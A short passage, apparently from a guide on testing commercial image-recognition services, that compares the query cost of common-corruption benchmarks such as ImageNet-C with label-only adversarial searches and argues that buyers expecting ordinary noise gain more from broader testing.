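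Budget often determines which tests are possible. Ilyas and colleagues cite an image service that charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries in 2018. At that price, running 1,000 pictures through all 75 conditions of ImageNet-C costs $180, while the median search with labels only takes 2.7 million queries and costs about $6,500 for a single picture. That search would also take 25 hours at 1,800 requests a minute, the rate that Google's image service allowed in 2019. Prices and methods have changed, but a buyer who mainly expects ordinary noise will usually learn more by using the queries to test more inputs and noise families and to repeat controls than by searching for the worst case for a few pictures.
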